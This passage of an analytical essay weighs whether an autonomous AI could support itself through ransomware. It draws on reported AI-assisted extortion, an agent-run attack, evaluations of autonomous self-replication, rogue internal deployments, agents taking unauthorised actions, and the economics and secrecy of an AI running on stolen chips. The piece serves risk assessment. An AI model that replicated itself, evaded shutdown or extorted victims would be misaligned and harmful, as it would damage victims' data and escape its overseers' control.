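A developer can also copy part of a stronger model's ability without breaking in, by training its own model on the stronger one's answers, which is called *distillation*. Denain and Wu note that Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models for this purpose. The copier still has to pay for training, and sending millions of questions through false accounts is likely to attract attention, as it did here.

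A stolen model would lose its advantage over time, because the thieves would have no research programme to improve it while the companies they robbed would release better ones. Stewart reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. A group that waits can therefore get much of the same ability from a free model, and the same ransom will buy more AI performance.

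## How much does the ransomware record tell us about an AI acting on its own?

People run all the ransomware groups described above. They choose the business and keep the money, but AI agents can now do much of the work. An AI that could do all of it and spend the income on its own chips would no longer need people. Nobody seems to have documented an AI doing this. The available evidence comes from criminals who use AI, laboratory tests, and comparisons between such an AI and the human groups.

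### What AI already does in extortion

In 2025 a single criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) says the operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude looked for weak systems, moved through networks, sorted the stolen files, suggested how much to ask for and wrote the ransom notes. Demands started at $75,000 and occasionally passed $500,000.

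The criminal set the goal, gave Claude written instructions and preferred methods, and pretended the work was authorised security testing. Seventeen victims a month is about ten times the pace assumed earlier for a two-person affiliate team. But Anthropic did not report that any victim paid, and it banned the accounts.

A criminal who rents a company's model therefore depends on a supplier that can cut off access, just as the sellers of fake Viagra depended on three banks. Open-weight models avoid this problem because nobody can cut off access to a model the criminal has already downloaded. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found in 2026 that recent open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

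*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes an attack, recorded by the security company Sysdig, in which an AI agent seems to have done everything from the break-in to the ransom note. The agent sent more than 600 pieces of code. When one login failed, it worked out why and sent a fix 31 seconds later. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records on a production server, deleted the originals and left a demand for bitcoin.

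The attack was badly set up for extortion. The agent displayed the encryption key once and, as far as Clark could tell, never saved it or sent it anywhere, so paying would not have brought the records back. The bitcoin address in the note is a standard example from programming documentation, but it is also a working address that has received about 46 bitcoins over the years. Clark couldn't tell whether the person behind the agent controls the address or the agent copied it from its training data, in which case any ransom would have gone to a stranger.

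Clark calls this attack the first documented case of ransomware run from end to end by an AI. That is a fair description, but somebody presumably started the agent, and Clark doesn't know who, what instructions they gave, or where the agent got the password to the victim's database. Clark also argues that running ransomware now takes no more skill than running an agent. That may be true of wrecking a database, but to earn money the attacker also needs a working decryption key and a wallet they control.

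### Earning, copying and staying alive

*Autonomous replication* means that an AI obtains money and computing power, sets up copies of itself and keeps them running without human control. An early definition, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) from the research organisation METR, requires the AI to be able to make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime, and use it to get more computing power. The AI must also be able to install itself on new machines, improve itself, and notice when a plan has failed and try another. It doesn't have to be able to escape from its developer, because somebody else might steal or leak its weights.

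AISI's *RepliBench*, published in 2025, splits the problem into 20 separate tests in four areas. The institute ran them on seven leading models in a closed environment with simulated cloud companies and payment services.

| Area | Example of a task | How models did in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Copy a model's files from a protected server | Struggled against realistic defences |
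| Obtaining resources | Open an account with a cloud company | Good at buying computing, failed identity checks |
| Replicating onto compute | Set up working copies on other machines | Struggled |
| Persistence | Keep control of a network of machines | Struggled |

On 15 of the 20 tests, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. That standard is generous, since a model that succeeds in only 7% of single attempts would meet it. An AI filling in an order form may get ten tries, but one trying to get past a security team is much less likely to, because the team may shut it out after the first failure.

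Every model failed the identity check, which required a convincing photograph and a matching identity card. AISI thought this would keep an AI out of the ordinary financial system unless people helped it, but expected better image generators to raise the scores.

Overall scores on the tests did rise quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by summer 2025. The models were still better at getting money and computing power than at setting up copies of themselves and keeping them running. AISI considered them unlikely to succeed in the real world and had no evidence of a model trying to copy itself without being asked. It doesn't seem to have published a newer score.

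### Putting the steps together

A model that can do each step separately may still fail to do them in a row. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested several of the steps together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told a model to break into a server, copy a complete working AI onto it and check that the copy answered questions.

| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
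|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 2026 | 33% |

These rates leave out runs in which the model refused, and GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time. The Claude and GPT models couldn't copy themselves, because their weights stay with their developers, so they installed an open-weight Qwen model instead.

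In one experiment, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a machine in Canada, and it broke into a server in the United States and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the next copy to one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The paper describes only one run of this kind, so it shows that a chain is possible but not how often one would work.

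The servers were easy targets. Each had one known type of flaw and none of the usual defences, and the model knew its target's address. The server also needed a suitable chip, which few machines on the open internet have. The number of copies grows only if each copy makes more than one other, on average, before somebody shuts it down. At a success rate of 33%, a copy would have to find more than three equally easy targets. It might have time, because each copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to make and, according to a figure Air and colleagues cite, companies typically take ten days to detect an intruder. Finding the targets is probably harder, and the experiment didn't test that.

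An AI that can't steal enough chips has to pay for them, and AI has done badly at earning money so far. The most direct test of earning power in these studies is one mentioned in METR's 2026 Frontier Risk Report, as summarised by Wiblin (2026) in *Landmark new METR report*. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as possible, and it made nothing in four runs. Four days is short even for a criminal, since a single Maze attack could take three weeks, and newer models may do better.

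METR focused mainly on AI inside the companies that build it. It concluded that agents at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI could start small *rogue deployments*, which are agents running on a company's chips without its permission. METR's David Rein spent three weeks at Anthropic looking for weaknesses and found that about one copy of a frontier model could run hidden. If a model kept acting against Anthropic, Rein expected the company to catch it within days, or weeks at most. Anthropic's best internal models were also poor judges of how to stay hidden, doing little better than chance at telling 16 plans that would work from 16 that wouldn't.

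An AI also has to be willing to break the law, and some agents have done harmful things that nobody asked for. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The agents had been given a puzzle to solve, and nothing suggests that they were seeking money or trying to copy themselves. A model may commit a crime just because it seems useful for the task, even if it has no drive to survive. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

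### Workers without wages or prison sentences

The ransomware record understates an AI's prospects most clearly on labour costs. Wages are about 80% of a large group's running costs. A Conti programmer paid $2,000 a month cost around $12 an hour, while the chip that ran Qwen3.6-27B rents for $1 to $2 an hour and can run all night.

In the earlier affiliate accounts, the two-person team's own time cost $2,400 per attack. Suppose an AI did the same work equally well for $1,000 in computing. If 28% of victims paid, the average ransom needed to cover all costs would fall from about $22,000 to $15,000. An AI could therefore profitably attack organisations that are too small to be worth a person's time. However, the JADEPUFFER attack gives reason to doubt that an AI would do the work equally well.

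An AI can't go to prison either, so it would not be deterred by the tactics used against ransomware gangs, such as naming a leader or offering $10 million for information. The ransomware record understates an AI's prospects here too, but only slightly, because criminals who stay in Russia already run little risk of arrest. Any people the AI hired to pass identity checks or exchange cryptocurrency could still be arrested, and they would want to be paid for that risk.

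Fear also restrains human groups a little, as it did when Black Basta's members considered giving the Ascension hospitals a free decryptor. An AI without that fear might keep attacking hospitals until it provoked the kind of response that shut down DarkSide.

### Colleagues who are copies

Large ransomware groups suffer from leaks and quarrels over money. Copies of one AI model have no commissions to argue about, and they may cooperate without much organisation. SecurityBrief UK reported that separate agents in the AISI incident appeared to collaborate by reusing material that others had left publicly online. This is weak evidence that the agents were loyal to each other, since an agent might use any helpful file it found.

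But copies also have the same faults. In a human group as large as Conti, somebody is very likely to leak, though each person knows only part of the business. Investigators might never find a flaw that all the copies share, but if they did, it could expose every copy at once.

Some AI agents also give themselves away by writing down too much. The code in the JADEPUFFER attack was full of comments explaining what the agent was doing and why it had chosen each target. Investigators got a similar view inside Conti only because someone leaked the group's chats. So the ransomware record probably leads us to underestimate how well copies of an AI would share money and overestimate how well they would keep secrets.

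None of this would help an AI deal with outsiders. It would still need to convince victims that paying works and find launderers who wouldn't steal from it.

### Cash, chips and refuge

Judging an AI by the ransomware record would underestimate its prospects in one respect, because it might not need to turn cryptocurrency into cash. Ransomware groups need cash for their members' living expenses, while an AI needs only computing power. If it found a provider that accepted cryptocurrency and didn't check identities, it could skip the exchange and the cash broker. If it ran on hacked servers, it might not need ransoms at all.

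An AI could also reinvest everything, because it would not need to save for retirement. If an AI replaced the two affiliates and used $1,000 of computing for each of 20 attacks a year, it would spend about $86,000 and have about $180,000 left, enough to run two such operations the next year. The business could double every year for as long as victims kept paying at the same rate.

An AI's dependence on chips is a much greater handicap, and in this respect the ransomware record makes its prospects look much better than they are. LockBit could rebuild after police seized its servers because its members still had their skills and contacts. An AI runs on its servers, so a provider that switches off the chips stops it from working, planning and defending itself. Saved weights take up little room (about 119 gigabytes for the larger Qwen model that copied itself), but they do nothing until a person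 or another running copy starts them.

This also makes secrecy more important for an AI. LockBit could advertise openly and stay in business for years while the police knew its name. An AI on rented or stolen chips may last only until the owner finds out what is running on them.

The ransomware record also makes an AI's prospects look better than they are, because many of the most successful groups have had a refuge. Russia's tolerance protects the groups' members, who can live in St Petersburg while their servers are somewhere else. An AI would need a refuge for the chips it runs on, and a building full of expensive chips is easy to find and has an owner with a business to lose. A government might shelter an AI anyway, but would probably want to control it, and then the AI would no longer be acting on its own.

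### Enough to live on, or too little to grow?

One reading of the ransomware record is that it proves an actor with no legal identity can support itself online. Victims have paid more than half a billion dollars every year since 2020. LockBit accepted strangers as affiliates for a small fee, so an AI wouldn't necessarily have to build its own criminal business. An affiliate keeps about $42,900 from a typical ransom, enough to rent the chip for one copy of Qwen3.6-27B for two and a half to five years. On this reading, it hardly matters that ransomware could never pay for frontier AI, because keeping an AI running costs so much less.

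The same record can be read as a reason not to expect much growth. As the number of groups has grown, they have mostly split the same total income or less. An AI that started with the affiliates' $333,500 in ransoms and doubled its income every year would need more than 11 years to match the whole trade's 2025 income, and most groups close within two years. Many newcomers never get started, as LockBit's leaked panel showed.

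The ransomware record is good evidence that an AI with the skills of a competent affiliate could cover the cost of a few chips by running a small, careful operation, but poor evidence that the operation could become large. An AI would avoid some of the problems that hold back human groups, such as wages, quarrels and early retirement. The main reason income has stayed flat, though, is that victims refuse to pay, and this would limit an AI just as much. Victims might refuse even more often if AI attackers became known for losing decryption keys.

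Income is also a bad measure of the harm an AI could do. The JADEPUFFER attack may have earned nothing, but it destroyed its victim's records. A person whose attacks earn nothing will probably give up or find other work, but an AI on stolen chips could keep attacking at little cost to itself, and each attack could destroy somebody's data.

An AI known to be acting alone would probably also draw a faster response than a gang with the same income. LockBit operated for more than four years before police got into its systems. AISI contained its stray agents within about an hour of discovering them, although this was easier because they were running on its own research systems.
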